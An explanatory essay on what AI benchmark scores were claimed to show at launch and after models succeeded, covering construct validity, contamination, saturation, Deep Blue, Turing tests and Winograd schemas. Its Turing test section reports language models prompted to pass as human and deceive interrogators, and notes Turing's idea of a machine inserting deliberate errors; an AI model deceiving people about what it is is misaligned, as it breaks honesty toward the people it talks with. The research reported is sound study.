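# What AI benchmark scores were said to mean, at launch and after models succeeded

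## How a test score becomes a claim about ability

An AI benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, a rule for scoring the answers and, usually, a public ranking of the systems that have taken it. Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years and had not delivered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how DARPA turned from grand claims about intelligence to narrow problems with shared data, and judged each system on examples its builders had not seen. Benchmarks have since become the main way the field decides what counts as an advance, and companies, journalists and regulators cite the scores as evidence of what AI can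 do.

A score only counts right answers. The people who build a benchmark generally say or imply that a high score would show something larger, such as common sense or the ability to do a programmer's job. When models reach that score, the same people often interpret it differently than they said they would. Whether they are right to depends on what connected the score to the ability. Psychologists have tested people for much longer than anyone has tested language models, and they have a fairly well-developed account of that connection.

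### An example test

Suppose some researchers publish a test of 400 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a railway timetable, a traveller's needs (such as arriving before noon, with at least 15 minutes for every change) and four possible journeys, only one of which meets those needs. The researchers believe the test measures planning. A model gets 360 questions right, or 90%. Guessing would score about 25%.

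Planning is the *construct* here. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Nobody can observe planning directly, and the researchers have only answers about trains. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading those answers as a measure of planning.

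To say whether 90% is good, the researchers need a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. If ticket clerks with unlimited time average 97% and online volunteers in a hurry average 81%, a model that scores 90% is above or below human level depending on which group the researchers choose. They also have to run the model inside a *harness*, the software that sets its tools, its memory and the format of each question. The model may score very differently if the harness supplies the timetable as text rather than as a photograph.

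Two things could make the 90% misleadingly high. One is *contamination*. If the questions are on a public website, copies of them, perhaps with the answers, may be in the model's training data. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this "basically inevitable at this point", even if nobody trains on the test deliberately, because training datasets are so large that developers can hardly clean them. The other is a *shortcut*, a way of scoring well without the ability. If the right journey in 350 of the 400 questions happens to be the one with the fewest changes, a model that always picks the fewest changes will score 87.5% without planning anything.

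### From answers to ability

Cronbach and Meehl examined how a test score comes to be interpreted as a measure of something. Their example is a questionnaire, test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A psychologist who uses X only to predict sweating needs to know little more than the correlation. But if the psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations to consider, such as that X might measure academic ambition. Deciding between the two takes other evidence, such as whether high scorers seem tense to people who live with them and whether patients with anxiety disorders score higher than others. Weak correlations are also evidence. If X is almost unrelated to vocational aims or social class, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Similarly, using the timetable test to predict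 how a model will do on more timetables requires hardly any theory, but using it to measure planning requires a good deal.

They also saw that a measure can become more trusted than the standard people first used to judge it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Later, thermometers proved more consistent than touch, a theory of heat explained why, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. So changing our minds about what a measurement means can be an advance in knowledge, but it takes a separate argument to show that a particular change is legitimate.

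In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick combined the different kinds of validity into a single framework that also covered the consequences of using a test. His 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test itself. A 90% on the timetable test may therefore support the claim "this model reads timetables well" without supporting "this model can plan." Messick named two ways for a reading of a score to go wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct. Or something unrelated to the construct may affect the scores, making the test irrelevantly easy for some test-takers (a stray clue, a familiar passage) or irrelevantly hard (difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge). In AI benchmarks, shortcuts and contamination can make a test irrelevantly easy, and an awkward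 harness can make it irrelevantly hard.

Michael Kane, a later theorist of educational testing, made this into a working procedure. Whoever proposes a reading of a score should write it out as an argument and then examine every step. For the timetable test the argument might run:

1. The model answered 360 of the 400 questions correctly.
2. Therefore it would get about 90% of new questions of the same kind right.
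3. Therefore it is good at planning.
4. Therefore a travel company can let it book customers' journeys without supervision.

Even the opening premise assumes that the answer key is correct and that the software reads the model's answers properly. If 12 of the 400 keyed answers are wrong, a perfect planner scores 97%. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, counts scoring as a separate inference because someone has to translate what the test-taker did into a number.

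The move to new questions of the same kind is called *generalisation*, and it is the part machine learning researchers understand best. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for it: the test questions had no influence on the model, they are a random sample from one population of questions, and there are enough of them. The standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions, shows whether there are enough. For a score of 90% on 400 questions, it is 1.5 percentage points, so the model's true rate probably lies between 87% and 93%. Contamination breaks the first condition, and adding more questions from the same leaked source does not fix that.

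Moving from a claim about timetables to a claim about planning is harder, and Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this step into two assumptions. *Extrapolation* is the assumption that the model would do similarly well on other tests of planning, such as drawing up a hospital rota or a delivery round. Researchers can test this empirically. *Conceptualisation* is the assumption that the questions capture what people mean by planning, and the evidence for this is mostly argument. A critic of the timetable test would point out that every option is already on the page, so the model never has to notice missing information or revise its plan when a train is cancelled.

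The final step, from ability to *use*, is sound only if the job requires little beyond this ability and the remaining errors are tolerable. A model that is wrong one time in ten may be excellent at suggesting journeys but do serious damage if it is used to buy the tickets.

Kane likens such an argument to a bridge of several spans, in which one failed span may bring down the conclusion however sound the others are. Broad conclusions are harder to support because they require more spans, each of which needs its own support. A benchmark paper that reports only scores and error bars has supported generalisation but none of the spans beyond it.

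### Sufficiency, necessity and progress

People who say that a benchmark "measures planning" may mean any of three things. A *sufficiency claim* is that a high score shows the ability is present. A *necessity claim* is that a low score shows it is absent. A more modest *progress claim* is that rising scores track movement towards the ability, though no particular score proves that a system has it.

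The timetable test can support one of these claims and not the others. The sufficiency claim fails because a model can score 87.5% without planning, by using the fewest-changes shortcut. The necessity claim may still hold, because a system that cannot pick a workable journey from a list of four is hardly a good planner. If the test's makers removed every shortcut but supplied the timetables as blurry photographs, high scores would perhaps support a cautious sufficiency claim, but low scores might only reflect difficulty reading the images. Bean and colleagues describe a common case of the same problem. Many benchmarks require a strict data format, and a model that is bad at producing it could look incapable of a wide range of other tasks. In Messick's terms, irrelevant easiness and narrow coverage undermine sufficiency claims, while irrelevant difficulty undermines necessity claims, and a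 test that guards well against one kind of problem can still be vulnerable to the other.

The ImageNet benchmark, a collection of photographs, provides good evidence for the progress claim. From 2010, an annual contest required programs to sort the images into 1,000 categories, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Other researchers later rebuilt the test set, following the original method as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, and it also held on several other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores can be used to rank models but not to reliably predict how often a model will err elsewhere. They consider the ranking enough for tracking engineering progress, but it would not be enough to show that computers can see.

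A claim of progress is wrong if each new model scores higher only because its training data contain more of the test, since the ability itself hasn't improved. Even when the ability has improved, the score doesn't show how much further it has to go. A score of 90% on timetables doesn't mean that a model is 90% of the way to being able to plan.

### Who is speaking

The claim also depends on who makes it. The paper that introduces the timetable test may correctly say that it covers the choice of rail journeys, one small form of planning. But calling the test the General Planning Exam implies a sufficiency claim that nobody has argued for. The publicity may go further and say that the test will show whether machines can plan. A company releasing a model then prints "Planning: 90%" in a table without the caveats, and a newspaper compares that figure with the hurried volunteers' 81% and reports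 that AI plans better than people.

The *launch claim* covers only what a benchmark's makers said at release, in the paper, the name and the publicity. A *later reading* is what makers, companies or critics say once models have reached the score. Makers who wrote a careful paper shouldn't be blamed for a headline, unless they chose the name that invited it. A review of 445 benchmark papers, led by Bean, found that about half did not define their construct, which leaves readers with little besides the name to go on.

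### How often benchmarks stop separating models

People reread launch claims when models start to score near the top, which happens often. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text-based benchmarks, drawing mainly on 61 reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers between January 2022 and November 2025. It calls a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. The definition leaves out human-level performance because good human baselines are often missing, and models may all beat people and still differ clearly from one another. If the leading models' scores cluster well below the highest achievable score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better kind of model may end.

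Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the measurement error in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error and falls towards 0 as R grows. They call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

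On the timetable test, with its 400 questions treated as 20, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90% give an index of about 0.95. If the fifth-best score were 82%, the index would be about 0.40.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 came out high or very high, 14 of them very high. That share, nearly half, depends partly on the setting chosen for the calculation. If the calculation used all 400 timetable questions, the 0.95 would drop to about 0.38, from very high to moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly moved (a correlation of 0.92). The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot separate saturation from stagnation. Nor does it show whether models have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as the good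 outcome, or merely reached the limit of what the test can distinguish. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, says that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid but weakens any inference from a small difference in scores to a real difference in ability.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for design features that delay saturation. When they analysed all the features together, age and size were the most consistent predictors. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the age trend, analysed alone, was too weak to rule out chance. Larger tests saturated less, partly because of the formula itself, in which more questions reduce the error and so lower the index for the same gap.

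Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference. Benchmarks that require free-form answers fared no better than multiple-choice ones, and generating questions from templates had no clear effect. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, but the sample contained only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Expert authorship was the one promising feature. Benchmarks put together by specialists were less saturated than others of similar age, though the authors warn that differences in age still complicate the comparison.

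## Chess and the Turing test

Researchers had two tests of machine intelligence, chess and typed conversation, decades before anyone published a data set of test questions. In both, the machine faces a human who is trying to beat it, and there is no answer key that could leak into training data. Advocates of these tests also made far stronger claims for them than most benchmark papers make now.

### The claims for chess

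In his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a computer might play chess. He argued that because most people thought skilful play required thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, went further, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

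Apart from the words "would seem", this is a sufficiency claim. It assumes that strong chess requires selectivity, Simon's term for sensing which few moves deserve attention. A chess position offers about 40 moves, each with about 40 replies, so a good player can't examine them all and has to be selective. Under that assumption, a strong chess machine must have selectivity too, which Simon thought was a large part of human thought in general.

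The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no, because programs that could do it "will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. On this view, beating everyone at chess is enough to show general intelligence. Hofstadter called his answer speculation and warned that his opinions might change as AI developed.

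### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4 to 2 in February 1996. In May 1997 an improved version beat him by 3.5 to 2.5, which Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, notes was the first match Kasparov had ever lost. A profile of Hofstadter, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), describes how the machine chose a move. In outline:

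1. It listed every legal move in the position.
2. For each move it considered the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on for six or more steps.
3. It gave each position it reached a score, using an *evaluation function*, a formula that adds up features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king.
4. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself, and played the move with the best result.

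Suppose White can play a bold move or a quiet one. Black's replies to the bold move lead to positions worth +3 or −1 to White, and the replies to the quiet move lead to positions worth +1 or +0.5. White should play the quiet move, because Black would answer the bold one with the reply that leads to −1. A program that has already examined the quiet move can abandon the bold one as soon as it finds that reply, without looking at Black's other options. This pruning is safe because the program drops only moves it has proved irrelevant, unlike a human player, who dismisses moves on a hunch.

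With 40 moves in each position, looking six steps ahead means examining about 4 billion positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second on average, so it could have gone through all of them in 20 seconds. Pruning cuts the number to about 128,000 if the program tries the best moves first, which leaves time to look much further ahead. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, says in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that most of the speed came from 480 of them. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credit the evaluation function, extra search in selected lines of play and a database of grandmaster games. People had therefore built a lot of chess knowledge into the machine.

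The selectivity that Simon thought indispensable had turned out to be mostly optional in chess, because a chess position has far fewer possible moves than a Go position. In Go, a position can have up to 361 moves, so searching every possibility six steps ahead means examining about 2 million billion positions, which would take a machine with Deep Blue's speed four months. Chess skill is some evidence of general ability in a person, because playing well uses abilities that are also useful elsewhere, but it is not evidence of general ability in Deep Blue. Davis points out that the program could not answer questions about what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

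### What they said afterwards

A few weeks after the 1997 match, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," reviewed a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997). He used an old comparison between chess and *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

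McCarthy complained that chess programs had abandoned some methods of reasoning and never tried others. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, as people do, but programmers gave this up in about 1969 because the programs sometimes threw away good ones. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, and programmers gave that up too. No chess program divided the board into parts and analysed them somewhat separately. McCarthy thought people would play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 almost as well as ordinary chess, while the existing programs would be unable to search deeply. He also said chess would become informative again if tournaments severely limited computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines.

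McCarthy (1989) had made the same complaint in a draft eight years earlier, when Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, had just beaten its first grandmaster. He wrote that chess programming had become a sport and a business, and that the machine had needed millions of times as much computation as the man. The earlier draft suggests that he was not belittling the later result because a machine had won.

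McCarthy's forecast about Go was only partly right. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a trained neural network to pick out promising moves, so brute force alone had not been enough. But nobody had programmed it to divide the board into parts, which McCarthy had called "absolutely necessary".

Hofstadter changed his mind before Kasparov lost the match. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only one game, he said in a New York Times story that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He said the machines' progress over the previous decade had led him to give up his prediction. He now drew the line at music and literature, which he said required a soul.

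Simon, the only one of the three men who made the 1958 claim still alive, stood by it. He admitted in the same article that he had expected computers to match people through selectivity, not brute force. But he thought Deep Blue was selective enough, since it could recognise and discard useless possibilities, and he was willing to call what it did thinking. McCarthy later added a footnote to his review saying he had heard that Deep Blue pruned some moves in the human way, deep in its search. That supports Simon's view only slightly, because the machine still depended on examining vastly more positions than any person could.

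After the 1996 match, Davis called Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved" but said that Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find and exploit the program's weaknesses, and Davis took this power of abstraction to be what Hofstadter really meant. Kasparov lost a year later. Davis had already said that the point would stand even if a later program won. This is the weakest part of his defence, because a match that counts for a thesis when the human wins should count at least a little against it when the human loses.

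### What Turing proposed

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the conversation test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which began with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine both claim to be the human.

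Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He offered these figures only as a guess about the state of technology around 2000, though people have often treated them as the pass mark.

Turing clearly did not claim that a machine must pass the test to count as thinking. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be unable to pass for a man, just as a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he is slow at arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that the objection would not matter if a machine did play the imitation game well.

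It is harder to say whether Turing made a sufficiency claim. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he could hardly say that the game answers it. But he also called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'", and he defended it as one. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of what it felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning such a machine about its sonnet, asking why it had written "a summer's day" and whether "a winter's day" would do as well. Examiners use this kind of oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing thought that if the machine's answers were as good and as sustained as a student's, we would have no fair reason to treat it differently. In practice, that is a claim that doing well under sustained, searching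 questioning is sufficient. He never said that fooling 30% of people for five minutes would show that a machine thinks.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at UC San Diego, circulated the results of a full three-party Turing test in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen for up to five minutes with two witnesses at once, one a person and one an AI system, then said which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

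All the language models received a short prompt with recent news and details of the game. It told them that they were taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so 50% means that it did as well as the real people.

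| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups | 15-minute replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

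LLaMa's pass is weaker than GPT-4.5's because it rests on the researchers being unable to show that interrogators did better than guessing. With only 108 undergraduate games, a result of 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 beat the humans in both groups by more than chance could explain. Turing's forecast corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that rate over the two groups even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted.

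Some readers wanted a harder test. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, did not want to say that AI had passed until it did so under other conditions. Jones and Bergen's replication addressed one likely objection, that five minutes is too short, by having another 205 online workers play 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators again failed to pick out the models.

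### What the passing models had shown

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness or, strictly speaking, how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human. They do not conclude that GPT-4.5 thinks. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of language, such as a typo. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, and that seeing how they passed the test "forces us to rethink what it measures". Turing had foreseen that a machine would put deliberate errors into its arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

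The win rates are better evidence for this reading than the interrogators' explanations. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns people's words back into questions, although GPT-4o is far more capable by almost any other measure. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled, from 36% to 73%, when the researchers added a persona to its instructions, but a few lines about slang do not make a model twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen fairly argue that the persona doesn't disqualify the pass, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind, but this doesn't make the result a measure of intelligence.

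They also deny that simple tricks can fully explain a win, because a winning machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This argument is less convincing because the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

A pass may also depend on who is judging. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, point out that a judge can fail either because the machine's text contains no clues or because the judge misses them. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They measured accuracy with d′, a statistic that is 0 for guessing and rises as the judge gets better. When people had to pick out the AI's answer, their d′ fell from 1.36 against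 GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 judged GPT-5's answers, it scored 2.09. A simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did contain clues, many of which people missed. The study used single written answers rather than live chats, so it doesn't overturn Jones and Bergen's finding, but it does show that when some judges can't tell a machine's text from a person's, others might still be able to.

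### The AI effect

Many AI researchers have long complained about episodes like these, in which a problem stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the *AI effect*, in *Machines Who Think*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people dismiss each piece of AI as mere computation as soon as they understand it. Turing had noticed the effect in 1950, when he wrote that people who learn how a machine does something tend to find the method "really rather base". *Gödel, Escher, Bach* itself quotes a version of the complaint, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

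A change of view is ad hoc if the only reason for it is that a machine succeeded. Some reactions to Deep Blue were close to that. Many commentators said that it showed no intelligence because it searched blindly. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster may unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others. We call that insight because we don't see the comparisons, but the same process on a computer would look as blind as Deep Blue's search. If understanding a method disqualified it as intelligent, no machine could qualify, and neither could a brain once we understood it. IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use AI. Richard Korf, in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), called that statement inaccurate and harmful to the field.

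McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or only "a 'little bit'", because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Anyone can check what else a machine can do, and a broader machine would escape this objection, so it is not ad hoc. McDermott and Hofstadter used the same comparison with flight but drew opposite lessons from it. McDermott argued that Deep Blue really thinks about chess, just as an aeroplane really flies though it doesn't flap its wings, while Hofstadter took the aeroplane to show that flapping was never necessary. Both can be right, since McDermott was talking about the result and Hofstadter about the process humans use to reach it. The 1958 claim depended on the result requiring that process, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't.

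Hofstadter therefore had a good reason to give up his claim about chess, but much less reason to replace it with one about music and literature. He had just learnt that a machine could reach the top level of an art he admired by a method he hadn't expected, and he gave no argument that the same couldn't happen with composing. In 1996 Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, a question that fits this part of Hofstadter's reply well.

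Jones and Bergen's response to the Turing test does not fit the AI effect well, because the AI effect involves playing down the machine, and Bergen played down the test. He granted that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. They had reached much the same view before the three-party result. In their earlier two-party study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time, and Jones and Bergen already gave style and social manner a larger role than traditional intelligence in their analysis.

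The change does not refute Turing's stronger claim, because hardly any interrogator questioned a witness the way his examiner questioned the sonnet-writer. Testing that claim would require interrogators who know how to probe for understanding and have time to do it. Jones and Bergen propose several steps toward such a test, including sessions of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, and payment for correct verdicts.

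## Winograd schemas, GLUE and SuperGLUE: tests of language understanding

Some researchers wanted to replace the Turing test long before GPT-4.5 passed it. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a multiple-choice quiz about pronouns. He expanded the proposal in 2012 with the AI researchers Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They objected that Turing's game makes a machine pretend to be someone it isn't and lets it avoid hard questions with jokes and small talk. A question with two possible answers prevents that and can be graded without a judge.

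### How a Winograd schema works

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most readers don't notice the ambiguity. They seem to rely on knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. In one, the reason is that "they" feared violence, and in the other, that "they" advocated it.

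The test presents one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the program must say what the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the first noun, or always picks the nearest one, will be right half the time. Any clue that appears in both sentences points to the wrong answer in one of them, so the program has to use the word that changes.

Levesque and his co-authors also required the answer to be obvious to an ordinary adult but impossible for a program to find by matching words alone. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. The questions had to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably answer them. A sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it was going so fast failed this condition, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.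 They changed the racecar to a delivery truck. The questions had to come from a hidden collection, and a program had to get nearly all of them right, as people would.

### What right answers would show

The strongest form of their claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly, without taking hints from their paper, would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They thought it best to make a weaker claim, that such a machine would be showing behaviour that we would call thinking in a person. Both are sufficiency claims, though the weaker one leaves open whether the machine really thinks. They also made a necessity claim, that a program that gets the answers wrong plainly has "serious gaps in its understanding".

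Publicity for the later contest made more modest claims. The Commonsense Reasoning website describes the challenge as possibly "a promising method for tracking progress" in automating common sense. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz praised the simple format because it could cover many areas of commonsense knowledge.

The sufficiency claim assumed that a machine could answer these questions only as people do, by using knowledge about the world. Levesque and colleagues expected the winner to be a program with explicit rules about space, time and emotions. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge, would not conform to the spirit of the test. To hold both positions, they needed a way to tell whether a statistical system had picked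 up world knowledge, which scoring answers as right or wrong could not provide.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Its first round used 60 pronoun questions taken from existing texts, which lacked the paired sentences of true schemas. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page, the best of the six systems scored 58%, so the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round, which would have used true schemas.

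Researchers went on testing their systems on WSC273, a set of 273 sentences from schemas that Davis and others had published online. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the results, including these:

| Year | System | Score on WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based system that searches for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 63.7% |
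| Early 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

Language models learn to predict text, and researchers found a simple way to use those predictions to answer Winograd schemas without hand-written rules. They replaced "it" with each candidate and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. If "the trophy is too big" is more probable in the sentence than "the suitcase is too big", the model's answer is the trophy. Larger models trained on more text made better predictions and scored higher, and *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of one task, raised scores again.

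The fine-tuning data behind the 90.1% came from people who distrusted such scores. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so they paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new ones. They then filtered the questions with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, threw those questions away, and used the model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
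2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and had each classifier guess the answers to the questions outside its sample.
3. They removed up to 500 of the questions that at least three-quarters of the guesses had got right.
4. They repeated the last two steps until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

This left 12,282 questions. AFLite had removed, for example, a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve both by matching "exciting" to the balls he loved and "dull" to the blocks he ignored. The best model scored 79.1% on the filtered test, against 94% for people, but the same kind of model reached 90.1% on the original Winograd challenge after training on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this record might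 show how much such tests overestimate models' common sense.

The filter did not keep WinoGrande difficult for long, as a system called UNICORN scored above 91% in 2021. Kocijan and colleagues found that the filter had also left 56% of the filtered questions without their twin sentence, so it was no longer guaranteed that clues common to both sentences would be useless.

Word association explains only part of the rise in scores on the original Winograd schemas. Researchers found that it could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. One asks whether a fallen tree or the roof it crashed through has to be "repaired", a word that usually goes with roofs. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score only about 57%. Leaked answers don't explain the whole rise either. In June 2019 a version of RoBERTa scored 89% on a test made from 145 unpublished examples, though some lacked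 a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Subtler cues could still have helped. When Elazar and colleagues (2021) tightened the scoring, data and training, existing models' scores dropped significantly.

### What the proposers took back

Davis and Morgenstern wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with three others, including Vid Kocijan, who had led the work that reached 72.5% as a graduate student. According to the paper, the challenge was supposed to be easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense. They concluded that it had met the first two aims and failed the third, which amounts to withdrawing the sufficiency claim.

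They also admitted to specific mistakes. They had expected schemas to be easy to write, but Davis managed only about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural-sounding counterpart. It was often hard to say whether a schema met the conditions, because whether it is "Google-proof" depends on which texts one searches. The collection covered only a small part of common sense, with hardly anything on crafts or farming and only one schema about what people believe other people know. They had not required systems to explain their answers, because nobody knew how to grade explanations.

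Their most important admission was that they had assumed a computer would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. Newell, Shaw and Simon had made the same assumption about chess in 1958, and Deep Blue had shown it to be false 14 years before Levesque proposed the challenge. Hofstadter, who had learnt that lesson from chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 to warn that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would solve it. These warnings came before models succeeded, so the retrospective is hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards.

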